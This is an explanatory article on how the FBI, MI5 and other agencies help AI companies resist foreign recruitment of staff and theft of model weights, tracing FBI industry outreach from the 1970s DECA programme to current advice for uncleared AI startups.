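# Government counterintelligence help for AI companies against foreign recruitment and espionage

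## Foreign recruitment of AI staff and the agencies that work against it

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, preventing and disrupting spying by foreign states. During the Cold War, government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small group of arms contractors held much of the technology it protected. Today, much of what foreign governments want belongs to private companies, including developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The FBI in the United States, MI5 in Britain and several lesser-known agencies try to help these companies protect themselves through briefings, awareness campaigns and guidance. They also investigate possible crimes.

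An intelligence officer, a salaried employee of a spy service, usually gets someone who already has access to hand things over, and rarely steals anything in person. A person who secretly works for a foreign state in this way is called a foreign agent, a term unrelated to the AI industry's use of "agent" for software. Companies worry more broadly about the insider threat, which is the risk that someone with authorised access misuses it, whether willingly, under pressure or by mistake. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, David Feith listed insiders, hacking and distillation as dangers to AI laboratories. In distillation, a rival copies a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions.

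The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks, said in December 2026 that foreign intelligence threats "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). FBI Director Kash Patel has called protecting advanced American AI a top counterintelligence priority (The Korea Daily, *Silicon Valley*, 2026). At a House hearing in July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo argued that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy service, would now be looking at the companies that build the most capable models (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

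None of these statements includes a count of attempts, and agencies that describe a growing threat are often also asking for a larger mission. Court findings are stronger evidence. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Theft of trade secrets is the US crime of stealing valuable confidential business information. It becomes economic espionage when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its instrument. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a spy service recruited the thief, so the conviction alone doesn't show that one recruited Ding.

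### What an AI employee knows or can reach

A model's weights hold more of an AI company's value in one place than anything else that could be stolen from it. They are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers without paying to train it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described its weights as high-value targets for state espionage in the prospectus for its 2026 share listing, according to a summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

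Few employees can access the weights, but many know something about training methods, such as how to choose and clean the data, which settings work at large scale, and which expensive experiments failed. Much of this knowledge is never collected in one file, but an engineer can remember it and explain it in conversation. A spy service that has hacked the company may therefore still want to recruit the engineer.

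Designs for chips and data centres are also valuable to foreign governments. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, and Feith estimated that those chips were roughly five times as powerful as China's best. He argued that a government that cannot buy the hardware will go after the people, designs and manufacturing knowledge behind it. Data centre designs cover how thousands of chips share power, cooling and network connections so that they can work on one model. Company plans are useful too, such as release dates, chip orders and negotiations with governments. Even a staff list helps an intelligence officer decide whom to approach next.

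A state that obtains any of this closes part of a technical gap without spending the time and money on the research itself. AI companies are also fairly open. Their employees travel, publish, change jobs and work with outside contractors, and much of the industry's progress depends on this.

### Four routes to an employee

A foreign intelligence officer can offer to pay for help, usually with something small and harmless at first. Later requests are harder to refuse because the person has already taken the money. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, has said that online recruitment has largely replaced "spy movie" methods, according to Steptoe's *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage*, a law firm's note on his remarks. In one version, a fake consulting firm commissions a paid white paper on a geopolitical topic. He describes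 this method in Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers*, a machine-written meeting summary. Other people help out of loyalty to a country, political conviction or resentment of an employer, and may care little about the fee.

A talent programme is a state-backed scheme that pays experts abroad to transfer their knowledge to the sponsoring country. Many countries compete for scientists, and accepting such an offer is generally lawful. It becomes a problem when a participant hides the arrangement from an employer or hands over the employer's secrets in exchange for a place. Prosecutors showed the jury that Ding had applied to such a programme in Shanghai. Feith lists talent recruitment among the ways China seeks technology in American startups, along with investors, research partnerships, suppliers and customers.

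When recruitment relies on **deception**, the employee may never learn that a foreign state is involved. Deception can also take the form of a job application. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. The company did not attribute these applicants to a government in that sentence, and ordinary fraudsters also use false names.

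Others build a friendship or a romance. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says an approach may begin at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app (quoted in Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets.

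O'Neill's list also includes persistent questions about sensitive business matters. Security staff use the term elicitation for drawing out sensitive information through seemingly ordinary conversation. The questioner might flatter an expert, or make a deliberate mistake and wait for the expert to correct it. Each answer can look harmless, and the employee may not notice that anything happened.

**Coercion.** A state can threaten to expose an employee's affair or debts. If the employee has relatives living under its control, it can threaten their jobs, passports or liberty. There is less public evidence of AI staff being coerced than of the other methods being used on them. Anthropic warned in the same filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its employees after they join, but a company about to sell shares has to tell investors about risks, whether or not they have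 occurred. Constantin also mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, an American data analysis company. The charge is unproven, and stalking alone does not establish an attempt to recruit. The people most exposed to coercion have done nothing wrong, and an employee who expects suspicion or dismissal has a strong reason not to report a threat.

In practice, these recruitment routes overlap. A friendship can lead to a paid favour, and the recruiter can later use the payment as blackmail. The concern extends beyond China. US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a listening device in a company conference room and was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

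### Who does what

In the United States, the FBI leads domestic counterintelligence and also investigates federal crimes, so it can warn a company about a foreign intelligence service, open a case against an employee and make the arrest. A company without government contracts will normally report a suspected approach to the FBI.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center is part of the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. The Center's home page describes it as the main body for coordinating the government's counterintelligence and security work. It writes the national counterintelligence strategy, assesses which threats matter most and sets policy on vetting and insider risk for the executive branch. Its *Mission & Vision* also lists public warnings and outreach to private organisations at risk of penetration by foreign spies,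 two duties that bear directly on AI companies. According to the Center's *How We Work*, it also leads the National Insider Threat Task Force jointly with the FBI, and it runs an awareness campaign named "Know the Risk, Raise Your Shield".

That is a long list for a small office. Federal News Network's *NCSC seeks to expand counterintelligence outreach* reported that Michael Casey, the Center's director in 2024, acknowledged that the office was small and said it worked largely by coordinating other agencies, so that each gave its own audience the same message. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) cited two unnamed officials who said in September 2025 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was considering cuts to the Center. An AI company is therefore more likely to read the Center's material than to meet its staff.

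Two other parts of the American system deal mainly with defence work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency supervises companies that hold classified information. The larger armed services also have their own investigators: the Army Counterintelligence Command, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations. They protect their service's people, technology and programmes. They may take an interest in an AI company that supplies one of those programmes, but they have much less reason to contact one that sells chatbots to the public.

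Fewer agencies do this work in Britain. MI5, the domestic security service, gathers intelligence on foreign spies and investigates them, but its officers cannot arrest them and rely on the police to do so. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a part of MI5, advises organisations on physical and personnel security, including whom to let into a building, how to vet recruits and how to handle a suspicious approach. The National Cyber Security Centre, a separate body, advises on computer security.

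### Cleared and uncleared firms

A cleared firm is a company that the US government has approved to hold classified information. Cleared firms must train their staff, run an insider threat programme, accept government security reviews and report suspicious contacts, meaning approaches that may come from a foreign intelligence service. In return, they get regular contact with government specialists who see such reports from across the defence industry and can recognise patterns that no single company would notice.

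Most AI companies have no security clearance because they sell to consumers and businesses, which doesn't require access to classified information. A company can't apply for clearance on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it because a contract requires such access. Some large AI developers do hold government contracts and have cleared staff, but the clearance rules exist to protect the government's secrets. Model weights that a company trained with its own money, for its own customers, are usually commercial secrets, and the company decides how tightly to guard them. Britain similarly has a facility security clearance for firms that keep government classified material on their premises.

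Supervision therefore depends on whether a company has government contracts, while a foreign service can target any company whose technology it wants. Feith thinks the gap is worst for startups, because a small company can become strategically important within months if a prototype works. He told the committee that Washington has no systematic way of noticing when this happens. Too often, he said, officials learn what a company has only after it wins a defence contract, suffers an intrusion or discovers a problem with an insider. He proposes voluntary help once a company's technology crosses some recognisable threshold, and binding duties later if it takes on classified work or sensitive contracts. He does not want to turn every promising startup into a classified contractor.

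Officials are aware of the larger AI developers, but the government's arrangements for them are also recent and loose. Defense One noted in July 2026 that the White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum technology.

### Warning, advice and investigation

"Help" can mean three different things to a company, and the differences matter when it comes to judging what an agency has delivered.

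Public warnings reach every company, but they have to be general. A defensive briefing is a government warning to a particular person or organisation that a foreign service is, or may be, targeting them. It can be much more specific, but it reaches only those the agency has already identified as targets. It also helps only if the recipient is willing to listen. O'Neill told *Fortune*, in remarks that Ma repeats, that by the time a security professional raises concerns, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen".

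Advice covers what companies should do whether or not anyone has spotted a spy, including how to check an applicant's identity, who should have access to the model weights, and how employees can report a strange message without fear of blame. It seldom depends on secret intelligence, so an agency can publish it for a ten-person startup and Google alike, though someone at the startup has to find time to use it. Feith would add designated government contacts and voluntary security assessments, which take far more of the agencies' staff time than publishing advice.

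An investigation concerns particular people and what they may have done. The company often supplies the evidence, such as access logs, emails and statements from colleagues, but may hear little in return while the inquiry lasts. Investigators may want a suspect to carry on undisturbed so that they can learn who else is involved, and warning the company too early can alert the suspect. The employer would usually rather cut off the suspect's access immediately, because its secrets remain within the suspect's reach while investigators hold back a warning.

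## FBI outreach to industry from the Cold War to the 2010s

The FBI has warned companies about foreign spies for about half a century, under a series of programme names. It first warned defence contractors, because they held government secrets. From the 1990s it also tried to reach firms whose valuable secrets were their own, as is true of most AI companies today. Its method changed less than its audience did, and in most of these programmes a company got a talk or a bulletin and the name of an agent at the nearest field office.

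### DECA and the defence contractors

In December 1978 the CIA's head of security told the agency's director about an FBI programme of company visits called Development of Counterintelligence Awareness (DECA). According to *Newsletter on Industrial Security* (Gambino, 1978), an FBI representative would visit a firm with classified contracts, explain the threat to that site, leave general material about spying and agree a secure way for the firm to contact the Bureau. The Bureau was starting with Top Secret contracts and planned to add Secret ones as it gained experience and money. Gambino added that the results would depend on the resources the Bureau put in.

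The problem was partly a by-product of détente. In a pamphlet of May 1978, which Gambino attached to the memo, the FBI counted over 300 more officials from communist countries in the United States than five years earlier, a rise of 15 percent. Commercial and exchange visitors from those countries had more than doubled since 1972. The FBI believed that a substantial number of these people worked for intelligence services, and that contractors held much of what they wanted. To show how an approach worked, the FBI told the story of an Armenian immigrant who worked for a firm doing classified research for the Pentagon. A friendly "cousin" from Armenia visited him, and one night the employee, who often took work home, caught the visitor photographing classified papers. The visitor appealed to Armenian patriotism, made mild threats and gave him $1,000. The employee kept quiet, and both men went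 to prison. The FBI had changed the names but said the events were real.

The FBI had given contractors warnings of this kind since the early 1970s, according to its later testimony to a House subcommittee, *FBI's ANSIR Program* (Waguespack, 2001). By 1991 each of its 56 field offices had a DECA coordinator, whose main job was to visit firms with classified contracts. Freddie Capps, who ran the programme nationally, wrote in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (*Focus on Foreign Counterintelligence*, 1991) that it directed FBI effort at the people spies wanted to recruit rather than at the spies themselves. In 1988 the FBI, the Pentagon's industrial security service and 11 contractors, including Hughes Aircraft, Lockheed and Northrop, formed a council to share training material. Hughes also made a 30-minute training video with the FBI.

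Capps considered DECA one of the Bureau's most effective tools against foreign intelligence services, but gave no figures. He worried that people were reporting fewer suspicious incidents, which he attributed to declining fear of the Soviet Union. In a June 1989 poll, 65 percent of Americans no longer saw it as an immediate threat. Any programme that relies on reports from the public is weakened when people feel less threatened.

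### A missile case in Silicon Valley

James Harper, an electrical engineer in California without a security clearance, obtained missile research through Ruby Schuler, whom he married in 1980. She had a clearance and worked as a secretary at Systems Control, a small missile-defence firm. According to Time's *The FBI cracks a case of missile secrets*, she let Harper into the office late at night and at weekends, and he copied documents in her apartment. In June 1980 he took the best of them to Warsaw, where twenty KGB specialists flew in from Moscow to examine them. They included research on protecting America's Minuteman missiles from a Soviet nuclear strike. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported Harper's later testimony that Polish intelligence had paid him $250,000, but Gertz (1985), in *Silicon Valley fends off 'cloak and data'*, put the payment at $560,000.

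The FBI learned of the sale from a high-ranking Polish intelligence officer who was secretly helping the Americans (Taylor, 1983, citing the FBI's affidavit), not from Schuler's employer. Then, in September 1981, Harper approached a lawyer and had him ask the CIA for immunity without naming his client. Harper's answers to the CIA's questions matched the Polish officer's account, and the FBI identified Harper. Agents arrested him in October 1983, more than three years after the delivery in Warsaw. He received a life sentence.

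A talk about charming foreigners would probably have done little to stop this, because Schuler's recruiter was the man she was about to marry. A colleague who asked why he was in the building on a Saturday would have been a better safeguard. The next big case in California was also discovered through the buyers. In 1984, Thomas Cavanagh tried to sell secrets of radar-evading aircraft, and the FBI noticed him because he had contacted Soviet missions in San Francisco and Washington. Agents posed as his Soviet customers and arrested him when he returned with more material.

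DECA can more plausibly take credit for recruitment attempts that failed. Jerry Guibord, the security manager at Ford Aerospace, which had 5,700 employees in Silicon Valley and did top secret work, told Gertz of six reported attempts to recruit its staff in four years. In one, a fluent English speaker who presented himself as a salesman sat down uninvited at an engineer's restaurant table on a business trip abroad and asked about the engineer's work. The engineer reported it, and the man turned out to be a suspected Soviet intelligence officer. Ford Aerospace ran its own lectures and film shows on Soviet recruiting, so it is hard to say how much credit the FBI deserves. A company of that size could also afford a security manager to handle such reports. Guibord said that Harper's arrest had made many people more alert, and that Ford Aerospace had checked its list of subcontractors to see whether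 Harper had ever worked for the company.

### The Library Awareness Program

Soviet intelligence officers also collected material that was not secret. In 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadiy Zakharov, a Soviet citizen on the United Nations staff who had got a graduate student to collect unclassified technical material from university libraries. FBI officials said they had taken an interest in libraries since 1962 and concentrated on New York after Zakharov's arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Seeks Data on Library User Probes by FBI*. Under what the Bureau called the Library Awareness Program, agents visited scientific and technical libraries and asked staff to look out for suspicious readers. Librarians reported that some agents asked about anyone with a Russian or East European name or requested borrowing records, which librarians in 38 states could not legally hand over.

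In June 1987 an FBI agent visited a library at Columbia University as part of the Bureau's Library Awareness Program. A librarian there told the American Library Association, which told the *New York Times*, and the paper ran the story on its front page that September, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *New York Times Exposes FBI Library Awareness Program*. The FBI replied that the programme was confined to New York. The next summer, the director of a research libraries' association told a House subcommittee that 18 libraries had reported approaches. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described this testimony as contradicting the Bureau.

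The FBI said visits elsewhere followed particular leads. This was partly true at the University of California, Los Angeles, where two agents wanted to know what a visiting Russian student had been photocopying. But an associate university librarian told the Los Angeles Times that the agents also encouraged a library employee to watch for suspicious-looking people in general.

James Geer, who headed the FBI's intelligence division, defended the library programme to the subcommittee in July 1988. He said it aimed to alert librarians to oddities, such as an agricultural attaché who asks for material on a form of energy used in radar. That same day the library association's council condemned the programme and called for it to stop, according to College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline*. The FBI made matters worse by running background checks on 266 people to find out whether a Soviet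 propaganda campaign lay behind the protests. When the checks came to light, the Bureau's spokesman called them "minimal checks" and would not comment on whether the library programme still existed, the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Checked on Critics of Its Library Probes* reported. The FBI never announced an end to the programme.

The FBI's outreach to librarians probably produced little. The groups that sued the FBI for its files, which were not neutral, knew of no librarian who had cooperated. Defence contractors that talked to agents were protecting their own secrets and contracts, whereas librarians had no secrets to lose and were being asked about readers whose privacy the library had promised to protect. An AI company that holds both valuable model weights and records of its customers' conversations has reason to care both about requests to help protect its secrets and about requests for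 information on its customers.

### ANSIR and the Economic Espionage Act

After the Cold War, the FBI found that a surprising number of America's allies were using their intelligence services to take commercial information from US companies. Waguespack told the House subcommittee that old adversaries had also expanded their interests to include this information. Most of it was unclassified, and many of the companies that owned it had never had a DECA visit. In the 1990s the Bureau therefore widened the programme's audience and renamed it Awareness of National Security Issues and Response, or ANSIR. It also added terrorism and computer intrusion to the subjects that coordinators covered.

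The law had a similar gap. Espionage was a crime concerning national defence information, as the FBI's 1978 pamphlet said, so an insulation formula or a chemical process did not qualify, even if a foreign government wanted it. Members of Congress asked the executive branch to report on foreign industrial espionage and on any changes in the law that might help, and the National Counterintelligence Center responded in 1995 with its *Annual Report to Congress*. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made theft of trade secrets and economic espionage federal crimes, and gave the FBI the main responsibility for investigating both. A coordinator who visited an uncleared company could now offer a criminal investigation as well as advice.

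Through ANSIR, the FBI tried to reach many more firms without adding many agents. The program began sending bulletins by fax in 1995. Each field office could send them to as many as 500 recipients, and the FBI hoped to reach up to 25,000 companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Awareness of National Security Issues and Response*. Email replaced fax the following year. By 2001 the list had more than 30,000 subscribers, who had received up to 63 advisories in the previous year, depending on which of 17 sectors they had chosen. The program had no membership, and companies could get the bulletins simply by requesting them.

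The programme behind the list had one manager at headquarters and a coordinator in each field office. Coordinating was designed to take no more than a tenth of an agent's time, which comes to the equivalent of fewer than six full-time agents for the whole country. Waguespack called ANSIR a "good news" programme but also said that it was very small by any measure. He said the FBI did not have the resources to assess a company's buildings, staff vetting or handling of information, and he referred firms without classified work to private consultants. A company that suspected it was a target should call any FBI office, he said, and the Bureau would investigate.

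An uncleared company mostly received general warnings, and it sent back specific information if something happened. Every email from the FBI's ANSIR program was unclassified, and only people with clearances could attend the classified talks. However, the CIA sometimes briefed company officials directly, and it consulted the FBI before telling a firm that a foreign service was specifically targeting it, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

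In April 2003, the FBI suspended its ANSIR emails "until further notice" while it combined its outreach programmes and worked out ANSIR's role alongside the new Department of Homeland Security (*ANSIR Advisory*, 2003). The field office coordinators carried on, and the FBI told companies to call them instead.

### InfraGard and the alliances of the 2000s

InfraGard, which the FBI's Cleveland office started in 1996, came closer to an exchange, since businesses and public bodies could share information with the Bureau and one another about computer break-ins and threats to infrastructure such as power and communications. Waguespack gave its size in 2001 as 518 members in 56 chapters, or about nine in each. InfraGard never focused mainly on foreign recruitment of employees, but the FBI came to use it as one way to involve businesses in its counterintelligence work. In an appeal to business in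 Security Magazine in the late 2000s, the Bureau advised readers to apply to InfraGard and contact the counterintelligence coordinator at their local FBI office, and said it was "equally anxious to learn from you, the business community".

In 2005 the FBI created the Domestic Security Alliance Council for the security chiefs of large American companies. The FBI modeled it on a State Department council that shares warnings with US companies operating abroad. Members could exchange information with the FBI and with each other, which a mailing list did not allow. A startup had no obvious place in the council and might well not have had a security chief.

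The FBI also formed a Business Alliance and an Academic Alliance. It argued that companies that understood the threat would change their habits and become harder to steal from, which would also benefit the country. For universities, it created an advisory board of presidents and chancellors in 2005, according to CTOvision, a technology site that reposted the FBI's description. Through the board, the Bureau could ask people with the authority to decide whether a university would cooperate, whereas in the library affair agents had often started with desk clerks. By 2014 this board and a matching council of business leaders each met quarterly at FBI headquarters.

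Most companies would have met the programme through a field office. According to *Statement Before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Terrorism* (Coleman, 2014), more than 80 special agents were then working as "strategic partnership coordinators". They maintained over 15,000 contacts among businesses, universities and cleared contractors, and had given more than 7,500 talks and briefings in the previous fiscal year. This took far more effort than ANSIR ever had, but it still left out most of the country's millions of companies.

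### The Company Man and the 53 percent

Coleman, who then ran the FBI's counterintelligence division, had a new film for these agents to show, *The Company Man: Protecting America's Secrets*. In the drama, which runs just over half an hour, foreign businessmen try to buy an American manufacturer's secrets from a veteran employee. In spring 2014 the FBI sent DVDs to its coordinators, who answered questions after each screening. On 23 July 2015, after more than 1,300 showings to selected audiences, the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center released the film to the public as the centrepiece of a national campaign.

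Officials did not name the company in the film, but the plot closely follows an attempt to steal trade secrets from Pittsburgh Corning, which made glass insulation at a plant in Sedalia, Missouri. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri describes the case in *Chinese Business Owner, Employee Plead Guilty, Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets*. In July 2012 an advertisement in the local newspaper sought "technical talent" with experience at the company to lead a foam glass project in Asia. A source working with the FBI answered it. Ji Li Huang, who owned a factory in China, agreed to pay him $25,000 at once and $75,000 later for the formula and the manufacturing process. On 1 September Huang and an employee, Xiao Guang Qi, met the source in a Kansas City restaurant, where the source told them he would have to break into the engineering department. The next day the source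 showed them papers marked confidential, and they brought the money. FBI agents arrested both men at their hotel soon afterwards. Huang got 18 months in prison and a $250,000 fine, and Qi got time served and a $20,000 fine.

The case is useful for teaching because the approach came through a job advertisement, as many do now, and the company went to the FBI early. The company at first complained only about trespassers, according to WTOP's *American companies warned of rise in espionage* (2015). Dean Chappell, an FBI section chief, said the Bureau could then add what it knew about the men's connections in China.

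The case is a much weaker example of state espionage. WTOP called the plot "Chinese government sponsored", but the prosecutors described a businessman who wanted to open a competing factory for his own profit. Both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets, not to economic espionage. The FBI's own announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *FBI announces economic espionage awareness campaign*, referred to a "foreign competitor".

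The campaign's best-known figure comes from its launch, where Coleman said that the FBI had seen a 53 percent rise in a year "in the number of economic espionage cases that we're involved in". The figure counts the FBI's own cases, not foreign spies, attempted thefts, convictions or money lost. The Washington Times (2015) nevertheless reported 53 percent more "hostile intelligence agents". When Coleman repeated the figure at a conference the following April, Wilkers (2016) correctly described it as a rise in investigations, but still said that the rise had happened "within the past year".

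The FBI also did not say how many cases the 53 percent increase was measured from. The total was classified, and officials would say only that the cases were "in the hundreds". That could mean a rise from 200 cases to 306, or from 400 to 612. It is also unclear whether Coleman meant only economic espionage in the legal sense or ordinary trade secret theft as well. A year earlier he had reported growth of more than 60 percent over four years for both crimes, so the two percentages can't safely be combined into one trend.

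Coleman told WTOP that the number of cases had risen because hostile services had become more aggressive, the FBI had become better at finding cases, and companies were reporting more of them. He did not say how much each factor contributed. If the briefings and film screenings were working, they would have raised the number of cases even in a year when foreign spying stayed level.

William Evanina, who directed the Center, also cited a survey of 165 companies in which 95 percent named China as the main perpetrator of theft and attempted theft. The survey is useful evidence of what corporate security staff believed in 2015, but a single survey can't show an increase. In the same survey, 51 percent ranked threats from inside the company as their greatest concern, while 46 percent chose foreign adversaries.

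### The FBI's case for outreach, and the complaints

The FBI's strongest argument for its outreach was that companies had begun to call sooner. At the Senate hearing in May 2014, Coleman said that relationships with firms and universities were "starting to pay off" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft*, 2016). He said companies now called their FBI contact early, whereas previously the Bureau might hear only after an employee had left with two or three terabytes of data. He gave no count of early calls, but in the Missouri case one allowed the FBI to watch the thieves pay for documents that they never got to use.

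Many companies still preferred not to report thefts to the FBI. Coleman's written statement described one firm, by then the subject of an economic espionage investigation, that had taken an earlier theft to civil court without telling the FBI. Companies worried that a prosecution would expose the secrets they wanted to protect. They also worried about their reputation and share price, and Peter Toren, a former federal prosecutor, told The Washington Times that they had often decided a referral to the FBI was not worth the trouble. Coleman also said that in many FBI cases, the thief's colleagues mentioned their suspicions only after the arrest.

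The senators complained about what happened after a company did call the FBI. Sheldon Whitehouse, who chaired the hearing, thought the FBI was so busy tracking intrusions and warning victims that it had too few people left to build prosecutions. His colleague Christopher Coons said the Justice Department had brought just 25 trade secret cases in the previous year. There had been only ten economic espionage convictions since the Act passed in 1996, largely because it is hard to prove that a foreign government stood to benefit. An executive from the drug maker Eli Lilly was grateful for the FBI's cooperation but said that it and the Justice Department could never take on every case. Drew Greenblatt, whose Baltimore factory had about two dozen employees, wanted federal agencies to work together instead of separately. Both men were there to support a bill that would let companies sue in federal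 court, so they had a reason to stress the limits of criminal enforcement.

FBI outreach had always reached firms like Greenblatt's last. The early visits went to Top Secret contractors, and the later councils served large corporations. This made sense while few agents were available and a handful of firms held the most sensitive work. ANSIR was open to anyone who asked, but the FBI wrote its bulletins for "corporate security professionals", and a firm of 20 people rarely employs one. Harper had gained access through a small subcontractor, and by the 2015 campaign the FBI was making a deliberate effort to reach small businesses too.

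Outreach also remained personal. Waguespack explained that the FBI gave the coordinator's job to special agents because decades of experience had shown that companies preferred to discuss these matters with someone who had worked on real cases. In the 1990s every ANSIR coordinator also belonged to the main professional society for corporate security managers. A security manager who has met an agent a few times is more likely to call about something that may be nothing. The arrangement works less well for a company whose coordinator has moved to another post or covers 200 other firms, and hardly at all for a company that has never met an agent.

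## What the FBI and other US agencies offer AI firms without defence contracts

Suppose a 40-person AI startup in San Francisco trains its own models, sells them to hospitals and has no government contracts. A consultancy in Singapore offers one of its engineers $400 for an hour's conversation about medical AI. The first call is pleasant and general. On the second, the consultant asks how the company filters its training data and whether the engineer could send an internal document. The engineer makes an excuse, hangs up and tells the chief technology officer.

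The startup has no security chief and has never met an FBI agent. It doesn't have to report the call, because the duty to report suspicious contacts applies to cleared firms. It can get help by ringing the nearest FBI field office, where a private sector coordinator deals with local businesses, or by using the Bureau's online tip form. According to GAO's *National Security*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Office of Private Sector at FBI headquarters leads the Bureau's dealings with companies. The Counterintelligence and Espionage Division works on the threats, and field offices run counterintelligence task forces with other agencies. A founder doesn't need to know this structure, but whoever takes the report still has to get it to an agent who recognises the pattern.

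Getting help from the FBI may take a while. In September 2025 a former senior official told Defense One about an acquaintance who had contacted the FBI about a counterintelligence investigation and was told that the entire office was out patrolling the streets of Washington. This is a second-hand story about one office during a federal policing drive. Still, a company whose only contact is the FBI has no way around such a delay.

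### What the startup gets back

An agent who takes up the report will probably interview the engineer and ask for the messages, phone numbers and payment details. Justice Department rules let agents begin with an "assessment", which requires a legitimate purpose but no specific evidence of spying. During an assessment they can search government records, consult other agencies and interview people who agree to talk. To use more intrusive methods, they must open an investigation, which requires some information pointing to a crime or a threat to national security.

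The records search is probably the most useful thing the FBI can do here. The startup has seen only one odd consultant, but other companies may have reported the same email address to the FBI. The FBI may also ask the engineer to keep talking to the consultant, much as its source did in the Missouri insulation case. The engineer can refuse, and both the engineer and the company would be wise to speak to a lawyer before agreeing.

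A prosecution is unlikely. FBI officials told GAO that they struggle to identify and investigate "non-traditional intelligence collectors", meaning people who gather sensitive information for a foreign state but whose main profession is not spying. Their activities may be legal until the information changes hands, so the engineer may have prevented a prosecutable act by hanging up.

In return, the startup can expect a contact's name and direct number, advice on handling further approaches and perhaps a briefing for its staff. If the FBI holds intelligence it can release, it may give a more specific warning. The startup may never learn who was behind the consultancy, whether rivals got the same call or whether the FBI opened a case. An agent will not normally audit the startup's systems, vet its other 39 employees or advise it on whether to keep trusting the engineer.

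Large companies cannot count on a warning either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that officials never warned him that a businesswoman close to him might have ties to Chinese intelligence (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*).

The FBI shares warnings about hacking more freely. Its cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, described the Bureau's approach in September 2026 as "share until it hurts", Cybersecurity Dive reported. He asks staff to imagine the potential victim in the room and then justify withholding the information. The same rule would be hard to apply to recruitment. A company can block a malicious internet address without learning how the FBI found it, but a warning about recruitment often concerns a named person, who may be innocent or may be the FBI's own source.

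### Briefings and travel advice

The startup could also have asked for help before the consultant called. FBI field offices give talks to staff, have films they can show and, when they have reason to, brief executives privately. In spring 2026 the FBI released a video in which Roman Rozhavsky, its counterintelligence chief, warns about fake consultancies and AI-generated personas. He also describes foreigners who use stolen identities to take remote jobs at American companies, while accomplices in the United States host computers that make them appear to be in the country. This danger is greater for a startup that hires people it has never met in person.

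Rozhavsky says that federal law enforcement is ready to work with companies. The law firm Steptoe, which sells advice on such cases, suggests that companies decide in advance who on their staff should hear about a suspicious approach and when to call a lawyer or the FBI. It also suggests that they train contractors, including those abroad. A startup can take both steps in an afternoon, and they make a later call to the FBI more useful because someone will have saved the messages.

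Government travel advice covers employees when they are furthest from help. Michael Casey, then head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, told economic development officials in Alabama that online recruiters may offer promising targets a paid trip abroad, where they can be compromised and pressured to hand over more (Casey, 2024). The FBI's standard advice for business travellers is to leave behind any device they don't need and to assume that a hotel room offers no privacy. An AI researcher flying to a conference can follow this easily enough by taking a borrowed laptop that holds only the slides.

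Companies with operations abroad can also join the State Department's security council. The government sometimes warns companies about a country's laws as well as its spies. On 1 December 2026, it cautioned that Chinese regulations could seriously harm companies doing business in China (Nitzberg, 2026, *Trump admin warns companies of 'heightened risks' of business endeavors*).

### Employees under foreign pressure

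The US government uses the term transnational repression when a foreign state or its helpers threaten people abroad, for example by sending police to visit an engineer's parents in Shanghai. The FBI investigates such threats. *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes a case in Boston in which a Chinese student at a music college threatened a fellow student who had posted fliers supporting democracy in China. The threats were to chop off her hands and to alert China's security services so that they could target her family. In April 2024 a court sentenced the student who made the threats to nine months in prison.

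The authorities could act because the person making the threats was in Boston. If an official in another country makes the threat by phone, the FBI can record it, look for accomplices in the United States and advise the employee on personal safety. FBI field offices also have victim specialists, who can direct people to counselling and other help. None of this can protect the employee's parents. The government's public material on the subject deals mostly with dissidents and students, although an engineer with access to model weights may be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than either.

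FBI agents also investigate crimes. An employee who asks them for help before giving anything away is a victim and a witness, but one who has already sent a file may be confessing to trade secret theft. That employee should first see their own lawyer, because the company's lawyer represents the company.

The employer can often help sooner than the government. It can temporarily take the engineer off the most sensitive systems, on full pay and without blame, and pay for independent legal advice. Casey said much of what good insider risk programmes do is employee wellness, since colleagues who speak up early can get someone help before anything is lost. If the employer dismissed the engineer, everyone else with family abroad would learn to keep quiet.

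The company also cannot simply keep such people away from its best work. Federal law forbids employers with 15 or more staff, including the 40-person startup, to discriminate by national origin. Casey took care to say that the threat came from China's government and ruling party, and that Chinese Americans were often its victims.

### What the Counterintelligence Center still does for industry

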